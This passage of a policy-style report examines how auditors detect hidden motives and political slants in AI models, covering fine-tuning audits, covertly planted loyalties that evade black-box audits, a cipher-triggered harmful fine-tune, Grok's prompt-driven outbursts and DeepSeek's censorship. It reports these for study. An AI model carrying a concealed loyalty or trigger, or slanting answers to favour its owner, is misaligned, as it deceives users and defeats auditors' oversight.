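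Most runs also failed. If each run had an independent 13% chance of succeeding, ten runs would all fail about 25% of the time. If one succeeded, the auditor would still have to identify the correct report among nine wrong ones. An unsuccessful audit without the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

### Other studies that gave or withheld the data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, made a broader comparison. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which a customer could use to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models in eight harmful ways and five harmless ones, using data that passed ordinary content moderation. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 then gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits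 of every model with each set of tools.

The middle column below gives the probability that an audit of a harmful model produced a higher score than an audit of a harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| What the auditor could use | Probability of ranking the harmful model higher | Harmful models caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the model | 0.563 | 1.4% |
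| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| The data and its own questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| The data, its own questions and the standard requests | 0.849 | 35.6% |
| The data, its own questions and requests adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |

Reading the data worked much better than questioning the model, though part of the gap came from poor questions, since the standard requests did far better than the ones the auditor invented. The best result in this table came from using the data to decide how to test the model. One harmful model gave dangerous answers only when the user wrote in a particular cipher, which the auditor would have had no reason to try without the data. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask a harmful question. The fine-tuned model answered, while the original gave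 a confused reply.

The score fell from 0.849 to 0.788 when an auditor with the training data could also question the model. With only 13 models, this could be chance. It could also be because some of the "harmless" models had become slightly less safe. Egler and colleagues found that auditors with more ways to question the models sometimes noticed this, and the scoring counted it as a false alarm.

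These conditions favored reading the data, because the auditor had the exact dataset under suspicion and could also compare the model with its earlier version. Of the eight harmful models, the auditors were worst at catching the one trained through subliminal learning, whose data consisted of number sequences from which they could learn little.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar advantage for data when they trained small models to covertly favor one politician in narrow circumstances. Their fixed sets of audit prompts never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and seldom did so even then. A language model that read 100 random training conversations picked out some of the planted ones, which could have given an auditor the politician's name. This evidence is thin, since in each test on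 diluted data only three to seven conversations received the highest level of concern. Lamerton and Roger also expect that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that such a model would miss.

### Why Claude answered English prompts in Russian

Researchers implanted all of these behaviors, but early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had a fault that arose by accident. They sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example from Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's testing, a distressed user writes in English about drinking vodka at night while their mother sleeps in the next room, and the model replies in Russian.

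The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", although an auditor who saw only the conversation would probably have blamed the word "vodka". A description of the model's activations mentioned Russian several words before "vodka", at "next" in "the next room", and a component for Russia in a sparse autoencoder became active at the same word. Another description suggested that the message was broken English, "likely translated from Russian".

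Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, descriptions of the activations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool wasn't naming languages at random.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from slight oddities in their English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the post-training data into English but left the example answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to respond to slightly unusual English in another language. The researchers later found training data like this.

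The conversations revealed the problem, and the activations suggested where to look. But descriptions of activations often contain false details, so they could not have established on their own that the faulty pairs existed. Finding the pairs in the training data made the explanation much more convincing. Correcting the pairs, retraining the model and seeing whether it stops switching languages would be an even stronger test.

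It is less clear that the internal tools were necessary. As soon as the problem appeared, a developer could have searched the post-training data for English prompts with non-English answers, and might have found the same examples. But the activations did give reason to think that the prompts were translations, which could explain why the model switched languages for some English prompts and not others.

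### A wrong answer key and an invented company

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated one answer to a mathematics problem and repeatedly wrote another. In one transcript it worked out that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48, and it grew more agitated as it tried to correct itself. Before they read the activations, the researchers suspected that the model had memorized a wrong answer from its training data.

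The answer key for that problem did list 48, so training had rewarded the model for giving the wrong number. A description of the model's activations while it read the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Another method, which traces how components inside a model contribute to its output, linked the written answer to a component for saying 48 that was already active while the model was reading the problem. According to the system card, the behavior often occurred on problems with incorrect answer keys.

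The fault in this case was in the scoring information used for reinforcement learning, so releasing the pretraining corpus and the example answers would not have exposed it.

Training data can explain not only faults, such as answering in Russian or repeating a wrong number, but also behavior that looks like a value. When researchers used a particular prompt format to ask an early version of Claude Opus 4 about animal welfare, it cited instructions from a company called Jones Foods to avoid supporting the cause. The prompt contained no such instructions. An outsider might have concluded that a business partner had paid to influence the model.

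Jones Foods is a fictional company from a published AI safety experiment. Anthropic believes the model learned about it from transcripts released with that experiment, which had ended up in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 also cited the instructions but never followed them, instead objecting on ethical grounds and giving its own view of animal welfare. The two models therefore responded differently to the same invented instructions, and nobody could have predicted that difference by searching the data for "Jones Foods".

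### When to search the data and what to do with it

If an auditor can read or summarize a whole dataset, it is a good place to start, as it was for the fine-tuned models. A pretraining corpus is far too large for that, so the auditor needs something specific to search for, such as an unusual name or an English prompt with a Russian answer. Examining the model can provide those clues.

Some behavior may not come from any particular training document. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and tracing its internal computation supported this. The researchers had a useful explanation without searching for a training example about ignoring tools.

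But reading activations is not always enough to identify a cause. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether descriptions of its activations revealed when the hint had caused a wrong answer. The descriptions improved at this early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design improved them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. An investigator can find that out by removing the hint and asking the question again.

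Access to the training data also lets a developer fix the cause of a problem. If Anthropic had known only that the model sometimes answered in Russian, it could have trained the model to reply in the language of the prompt. That might have hidden the problem while leaving the faulty pairs to affect later models. Because Anthropic found the pairs, it could correct or remove them. If a released model had the same fault, outsiders could notice the Russian answers, but without the training data they could neither confirm the cause nor fix it.

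## Telling a developer's intent from accident

Anthropic traced Claude's Russian answers to faulty training pairs, and nobody has suggested the faults were deliberate. People tend to be more suspicious of political slants. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) describes US Vice President JD Vance's claim that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy objects that Vance seems to exempt the one developer already caught doing it.

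A model's answers alone rarely settle whether its developer intended a bias. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Both models often went against local opinion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

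Both slants are strong, but the percentages don't show whether either company wanted its model to answer this way.

### What the training data could add

The same slanted answers can result from a deliberate choice, a careless one or a polluted source, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that praises a government. People who favor disclosure argue that the only way to tell these cases apart is to examine the developer's inputs.

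*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for the topics a model refuses to discuss, which doesn't use the model's training data. The researchers concede that their method can't tell whether a developer trained a refusal on purpose or the model generalized it from other training, and that telling the two apart requires access to that data.

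The best examples for the argument come from synthetic data, because someone has to ask for it. The instruction to love owls and the description of a market-minded economist, both discussed earlier, came close to statements of purpose. The purpose of a dataset can also be obvious without the prompts that generated it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained it to remove political censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) explains that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Anyone who read those prompts and the new answers could have worked out what Perplexity wanted.

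Someone who read Perplexity's training data would have correctly concluded that the company intended to remove censorship, but might still have been wrong about the model its customers used. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight version of the model at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight less precisely. The compressed form refused to answer questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision form answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed form, and Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

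Some slants also enter after training. In the Convovo test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. When the researchers took away its web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). They also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. Much of Grok's apparent preference for Republicans may therefore have depended on what it searched for and found. The training data might explain why it chose those searches, but it wouldn't contain the results or the hidden instructions.

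### Orr's objection

Orr argued in October 2026 that data disclosure shows what a developer included but not why. Suppose a corpus contains almost no criticism of a government. The developer may have removed the criticism, its crawler may never have reached the sites that carried it, or those sites may have refused permission. The corpus would be identical in all three cases. To distinguish them, an investigator would need the filtering rules, the crawler's settings and some record of why people chose them.

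Orr argues that even when developers document a dataset, the documentation can mislead. People assemble datasets through trial and error, with early decisions affecting later ones, and afterward describe the process as if it had been orderly. Readers don't learn which alternatives the developer considered, so they can't easily dispute the developer's choices, and a more detailed list of the dataset's contents wouldn't fix this.

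If Orr is right, messages and test results from the time of a decision are better evidence of a developer's intent than an explanation the developer writes for publication. For example, a team might compare two filters, notice that one makes the model friendlier to a political party, and choose it for that reason. An email about the comparison would show that the team knew about the political effect when it chose the filter, while the corpus would show only the filter's effects.

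But a record of decisions can't replace the corpus, which is better for discovering defaults that nobody examined. Nobody decided to include the state-scripted passages that Waight and colleagues found on ordinary websites, so they might not have appeared even in a complete record. The record is more useful for establishing that someone intended a slant.

### Specifications, rater instructions and reward rules

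Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions on them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026.

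Outsiders can test models against these specifications. If Claude began volunteering opinions about abortion, either its training would have failed or Anthropic would have trained it toward something other than the published text. An audit could establish the departure, but choosing between those explanations would require more evidence. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported early results on how well the company's models followed that year's version. Such results measure whether training achieved the stated aims, but they can't rule out unstated ones.

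Instructions to raters are less polished and closer to the training. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees of Grok's developer, then called xAI. In a training document, xAI told the workers who label Grok's data to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Sample prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

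This is direct evidence that xAI wanted to influence how Grok treats political subjects. It is weaker evidence that xAI wanted a slanted model, since the company could say it was correcting a slant Grok inherited from its pretraining text. That defense has some basis, because the English-language corpora examined earlier lean left. It would be easier to assess if we knew whether the same guidelines also told workers to watch for right-wing slants, and where Grok ended up after the correction.

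The reward rules used in reinforcement learning can be even more informative. A rule that adds points for praising a named politician would leave little doubt about its author's aim. But a rule can contain a mistake, as the answer key with the wrong area for a triangle did. Developers seldom publish these rules, and none have become public for Grok to compare with xAI's explanations.

### Checking xAI's explanations for Grok

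System prompts are easier to check because outsiders can run a model with different ones. In 2025, xAI had to explain four episodes of Grok's political behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covers the February and May episodes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covers Grok's July posts about Hitler, and Willison (2025) quotes the company on Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

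| Month in 2025 | What Grok did | What xAI blamed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Avoided naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation | A change to the system prompt by an employee who had come from OpenAI |
| May | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An unauthorized change to the system prompt |
| July | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Old instructions that an update had brought back |
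| July | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions | The model's reasoning about who had made it |

xAI gave the most detail about the Hitler posts. It said that an update on July 7 had restored the old instructions for 16 hours, and that it had run experiments to find which lines caused the behavior. One line told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat users' hate speech. Changing the instructions and observing the answers is a sound way to find a cause, although xAI ran the experiments itself.

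PolitiFact quotes Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits xAI's account, because an instruction to match users' tone would make a model more compliant. Neither account explains why anyone wrote the instructions. Whoever wrote them evidently wanted a blunt and engaging chatbot, and presumably didn't want it to praise Hitler. So even here, where the instructions are public, the behavior was partly intended and partly accidental.

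New York Times reporters independently tested the effect of Grok's prompts by asking it 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right and answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left. A business version without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

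This supports xAI's claim that instructions outside the training data changed Grok's behavior. It also undermines the idea that Grok's slants came only from unauthorized edits and old code, because xAI's regular prompts moved the answers too. Musk had announced one such change. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates, which Musk worries about. His promise made it clear, even without the training data, that he wanted a different answer. However, the answers that moved left suggest that he didn't get everything he wanted.

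Other evidence suggests the prompts weren't the whole cause. In February, Fortune (2025) asked Grok about Musk and got the answer that he "amplifies disinformation". By April, testers found that Grok's answers no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests xAI may have used fine-tuning or some other control. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when people asked for more transparency about such controls.

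Grok 4's searches for Musk's views are the hardest of these episodes to classify. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the system prompt contained no instruction to consult him and asked for sources representing all sides. According to xAI, Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. Grok searched for Musk's posts when asked "who do you" support in a conflict, but consulted a range of sources when asked whom "one" should support.

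If xAI's explanation is correct, this was an unexamined default that happened to look like an order from the owner. But post-training could have rewarded agreement with Musk, which would produce much the same behavior. xAI changed the prompt and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model, which implies that it thought the weights were part of the cause. It had published no system card describing how it trained Grok 4. Access to the training data and reward rules would be more useful here than in any of the other episodes.

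### Whose intent it was

Someone at a company can make a change deliberately but without the company's approval. Someone at xAI chose to write the instruction about South Africa in May, but outsiders can't check xAI's claim that this person acted without approval. After the incident, the company began publishing its system prompts on GitHub and promised stricter reviews of changes. A published prompt lets people see what changed, but an internal log of who proposed and approved each change would be better evidence of whose decision it was.

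The pattern across incidents is also evidence of intent, though weak. In the February and May incidents and the July searches, Grok's behavior matched Musk's interests or opinions. If each had been an independent accident, equally likely to favor or oppose him, the chance of all three favoring him would be 1 in 8. People may also have paid less attention to accidents that went against him. Musk's public promises to change Grok's answers are much stronger evidence of what he wanted.

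### What audits of DeepSeek found without its data

The audits of DeepSeek's models show that investigators can build a strong case that a model's ideology was imposed without seeing any training data. The first evidence came within days of R1's release. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) found that R1 normally declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but could describe the protesters' demands, the use of military force and the censorship that followed.

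A model trained only on censored text would probably lack these facts. R1 had learned them and still left them out, so censored training data can't be the whole explanation. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast when it tested R1 on the 99 topics with the most articles in an archive of material censored or deleted from the Chinese internet. On nearly all of them, R1's written reasoning contained more words related to the question than its final answer did.

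Rager and colleagues tested how complete their search for forbidden topics was by first running it on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose safety training data is public. The search recovered about 83% of the 36 kinds of request that the data taught the model to refuse, compared with 77% for asking the model to list them. In this case, an audit without the data reconstructed most of what the data would have shown. They then ran the search on a version of R1 and found refusals on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered questions on these subjects, although it also refused requests about weapons, fraud and other harms.

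Telling intent from accident requires comparing a model with others. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a security firm had asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and concluded that it followed Communist Party policy. Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of 1,156 questions, apparently the same one, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the questions asked for something harmful, so a refusal was not evidence of Chinese censorship.

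Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 refused only 2.7% of them. It gave the rest stock answers favorable to China, such as the statement that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. In a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored all 30 answers on 66 of the subjects. Such uniform replies look more like the result of targeted training than a slant absorbed from millions of varied web pages.

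The US government reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek's answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate at which DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

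CAISI has a stake in the results. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that they show why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But academic researchers found the same kind of slant with different methods, which makes the basic finding more credible.

A model's rate of repeating Communist Party narratives is weaker evidence of intent than R1's stock answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot could have intended this gap, since Chinese regulators presumably care most about Chinese-speaking users. But American models also favor China's government more in Chinese, probably in part because their training data includes state media, so some of Kimi's gap may have the same cause.

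### What the audits leave open

The Chinese government is an obvious possible influence on DeepSeek's answers. A 2023 directive requires companies to teach their models to respect "core socialist values", according to The Washington Times. This public rule is better evidence of the state's intent than DeepSeek's training data would be, but it doesn't show whether officials asked for particular answers or whether DeepSeek went further than the law required as a precaution.

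The audits give some clues about when in training DeepSeek added the censorship. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, 10,030 in all. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of them, which suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship when it turned V3 into R1. The size of the gap is unreliable, though, because with prompts chosen this way, almost any other model would have scored lower than R1.

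Two of the audits also conflict. Rager and colleagues tested a version of R1 with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further on R1's outputs. It refused many political topics that the original Llama answered. Since the two models share Meta's pretraining, this would mean that DeepSeek's later training caused the refusals. But when Naseh and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model, it censored only 0.15% of their prompts, or about 15 of them. The teams used different prompts and different definitions of a refusal, and neither team explains the discrepancy, which the training examples might resolve.

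In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of a separate set of prompts about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. A company that copied R1's answers to improve its own model's reasoning, without reading them all, could accidentally give its model a Chinese political slant.

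A model trained on another model's answers doesn't always inherit its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that the American company CTGT trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's said the evidence showed that the state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't transfer. By contrast, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. Reusing a model's weights may preserve more of its slant than training on selected answers does, but these studies weren't designed to compare the two.

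### How China and the United States check for ideology

Governments that regulate the values of AI models also have to decide what counts as evidence. China's standard for generative AI checks both the training corpus and the model's answers. TC260-003, the technical document of 2024 from which the national standard developed, sets these thresholds:

| What the developer checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
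| Each source of data | Reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
| At least 4,000 random items from the corpus, read by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of the corpus, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuse no more than 5% |

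Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of unacceptable content, which also includes risks such as discrimination. The last requirement covers questions about subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by having its model refuse all sensitive questions.

A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough to estimate the unacceptable share of a corpus to within about 0.6 percentage points. But a corpus in which 0.1% of the text promoted some other agenda could still pass. The answer tests give the regulator a second chance to notice the effect of that text. Using both suggests that Chinese regulators don't consider either kind of evidence sufficient on its own.

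An outsider can learn more about intent from the published standard than from the corpus it regulates. The standard openly requires models to respect the state's values. The filtered corpus would contain little trace of the text that developers removed to comply.

The American rules make a developer's intent part of what counts as a violation. A July 2025 executive order set out two principles for language models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply them. Models must be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

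Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these is likely to prove or disprove that a developer encoded an ideology on purpose. An agency that wants more information can ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political questions. It can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with other governments' rules. Information about those changes would help show who imposed a slant, for example in a model altered to satisfy the Chinese standard.

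Neither list mentions the training corpus or the guidelines for raters. The Office of Management and Budget also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, which rules out most internal audits by the buyer. An agency therefore has to judge intent mainly from the vendor's documents and the model's behavior. If GPT's preference for Democrats came from its pretraining text, it would not breach the ban on intentional encoding, although an agency might still decide that the model wasn't neutral. The exception for visible judgments creates a different problem, because a developer that published a slanted system prompt could argue that users were able to see it.

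The memorandum tells agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Lawfare criticizes the administration for not imposing the promised consequences.

### When intent matters

A chatbot's political slant has the same effect on a voter who follows its advice whether the developer planned the slant or overlooked it. Knowing what causes the slant would often help a user more than knowing whether it was intended. Someone who learned that Grok's recommendations depended on web search could check its sources or turn the search off, without knowing whether anyone had meant it to favor Republicans.

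Intent matters much more for blame. The compressed Perplexity model and DeepSeek's original refused some of the same questions. DeepSeek appears to have trained its model to refuse them. Perplexity had tried to remove the refusals but then failed to test the version it sold. Perplexity was careless, but it would be unfair to accuse it of censorship.

Knowing whether a developer intended a slant also helps people predict how the next model will behave. A developer can fix an accident, such as mistranslated training pairs, once it knows the cause. A slant from the web will probably return in every model trained on similar text, including models from rival companies. A developer that wanted a slant will probably want it in the next model too, and may choose a less obvious method if critics noticed the first one. In that case, auditors can use what they know about the developer's aims to decide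 what to test. For example, after Musk publicly complained about Grok, it made sense to test it on the subjects he had complained about.

The case for investigating intent is strongest for secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to favor a particular person or group and to hide it. Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favor one politician, and auditors rarely detected the loyalty unless they already knew whom to ask about. An auditor who knew that a major investor or a government had commissioned part of the training data would have a name to try. But whoever plants a loyalty has good reason to keep it out of the specification, the published prompts and the rater guidelines. The examples used to train it are also the ones a developer would be most likely to leave out of a data disclosure.

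## What published data disclosures contain and whether they can be checked

An ideal data disclosure for someone studying a model's values would include the text from every training stage, the prompts used to generate synthetic data, the guidelines for raters and the reward rules. Developers of a few open models publish much of this. For most commercial models, the public gets only a summary written by the developer, and laws in California and the European Union set its minimum contents.

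### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. Before releasing such a system, or an update that materially changes it, the developer must post a summary of the training data on its website. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items for this summary, which the table groups into eight rows. The right-hand column gives examples of what an informative entry could reveal.

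| What the developer must disclose | What it could reveal about values |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | A state news agency supplied an archive |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | What the developer wanted a dataset to teach |
| Number and types of data points | Some answers carry the labels "preferred" and "rejected" |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it | A political publisher sold its archive to the developer |
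| Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information | Users' conversations may have influenced the model |
| Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | A filter removed state propaganda |
| When the developer collected the data and first used it | The data predates a change of government |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | A model wrote some of the training text |

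The law counts fine-tuning as training, so a summary has to cover post-training data too. It also requires developers to explain some of their choices. A developer that filtered out criticism of a government would have to state the filter's purpose, though an answer as vague as "improving quality" might be accepted.

The entry on synthetic data is weaker. A developer must disclose whether it used such data but need not explain why, even though the instructions for generating synthetic text are often the clearest record of what the developer wanted. The law also defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A model that writes answers from an instruction alone has no obvious seed data, so a developer could argue that the definition doesn't cover those answers.

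A truthful summary of the data in the owl experiment could describe thousands of lists of numbers written by a model without mentioning that the model was told to love owls. The twelve items also don't include the share of text from each source, the guidelines for raters or the system prompt. When xAI changed Grok's political answers by editing its system prompt, an accurate summary of the training data would have stayed the same.

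### What the companies published

OpenAI's summary lists public data, data from partners, and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It also includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The summary shows that both people and models wrote some of the training text, but not what OpenAI told the trainers to prefer, which model wrote the synthetic data, or what that data was meant to teach.

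Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI describes the data for its systems in one combined summary and says collection began around 2018. If one OpenAI model leaned further left than another, readers could not use that summary to explain the difference.

Google's statement is similarly brief and covers its generative AI services from advertising to Gemini. According to Shen and colleagues, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal or aggregate consumer information. They found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three because it gives some information about how the company acquired and processed its data. But they concluded that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change training practices. Anthropic's constitution is a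 much better guide to the values a developer intended than any of these summaries.

The vagueness comes partly from amendments to the bill. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that the bill was technically impractical and threatened trade secrets, legislators changed the requirement to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the amount of data as a range.

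### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of data and whether copyright protects any of it. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for these summaries. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025. Shen and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, from August 2026, the Commission could fine developers that don't comply.

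The template gives Europe two advantages over California. Summaries are easier to compare when every developer answers the same questions, and the Commission is clearly responsible for enforcement. But Shen and colleagues leave open whether the required information is detailed enough to be useful. The EU rules also don't give the public access to the data, so an investigator could not use a summary to repeat the search for state-scripted news.

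### The lawsuit against California's law

xAI, which is now SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and later asked the court to block the law while the case continued. It posted a short summary of its own data the day after suing.

The company's first main argument concerned trade secrets, which can count as private property. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking such property without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

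On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had mostly described AI companies in general and had not shown that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries. If the state accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance requires it to reveal valuable secrets.

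A summary that is too vague to help a competitor is probably also too vague to reveal a slant. Some evidence about values might inform the public without helping competitors, however. The public learned something about xAI's aims from its instruction that raters should look out for "woke ideology", but a competitor would learn little from it about building a better model.

xAI's other main argument was that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply:

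- Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.
- Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without being broader than necessary.
- The most lenient test applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products, and California wants the appeals court to use it.

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the law gives the public "information necessary to determine whether they will use" a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this argument, but he could block the law only if a win was likely.

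The ruling also suggests why a law aimed directly at models' values would be harder to defend. xAI had argued that AB 2013 was meant to identify datasets full of "implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that this language came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator. He added that nothing in the law suggested an attempt to regulate what models say.

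A law that made developers report their models' political slant would be harder to defend in court than one that required a bland list of data sources. According to Lawfare, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny in 2024 and blocked a state law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation in categories chosen by the state. Disclosures about political slant might be controversial enough for a court to block them too.

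On appeal, California has argued that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from. xAI contends that the only interest the state claimed in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

Several outside groups support the state, including a group of AI researchers and policy organizations that told the court nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That claim is too strong when applied to values, since investigators documented DeepSeek's political censorship without its training data. The argument is stronger when applied to finding the causes of a model's behavior, but the summaries published so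 far contain little that would help with that.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, however, a broad ruling for the company could threaten other transparency laws, including New York's RAISE Act.

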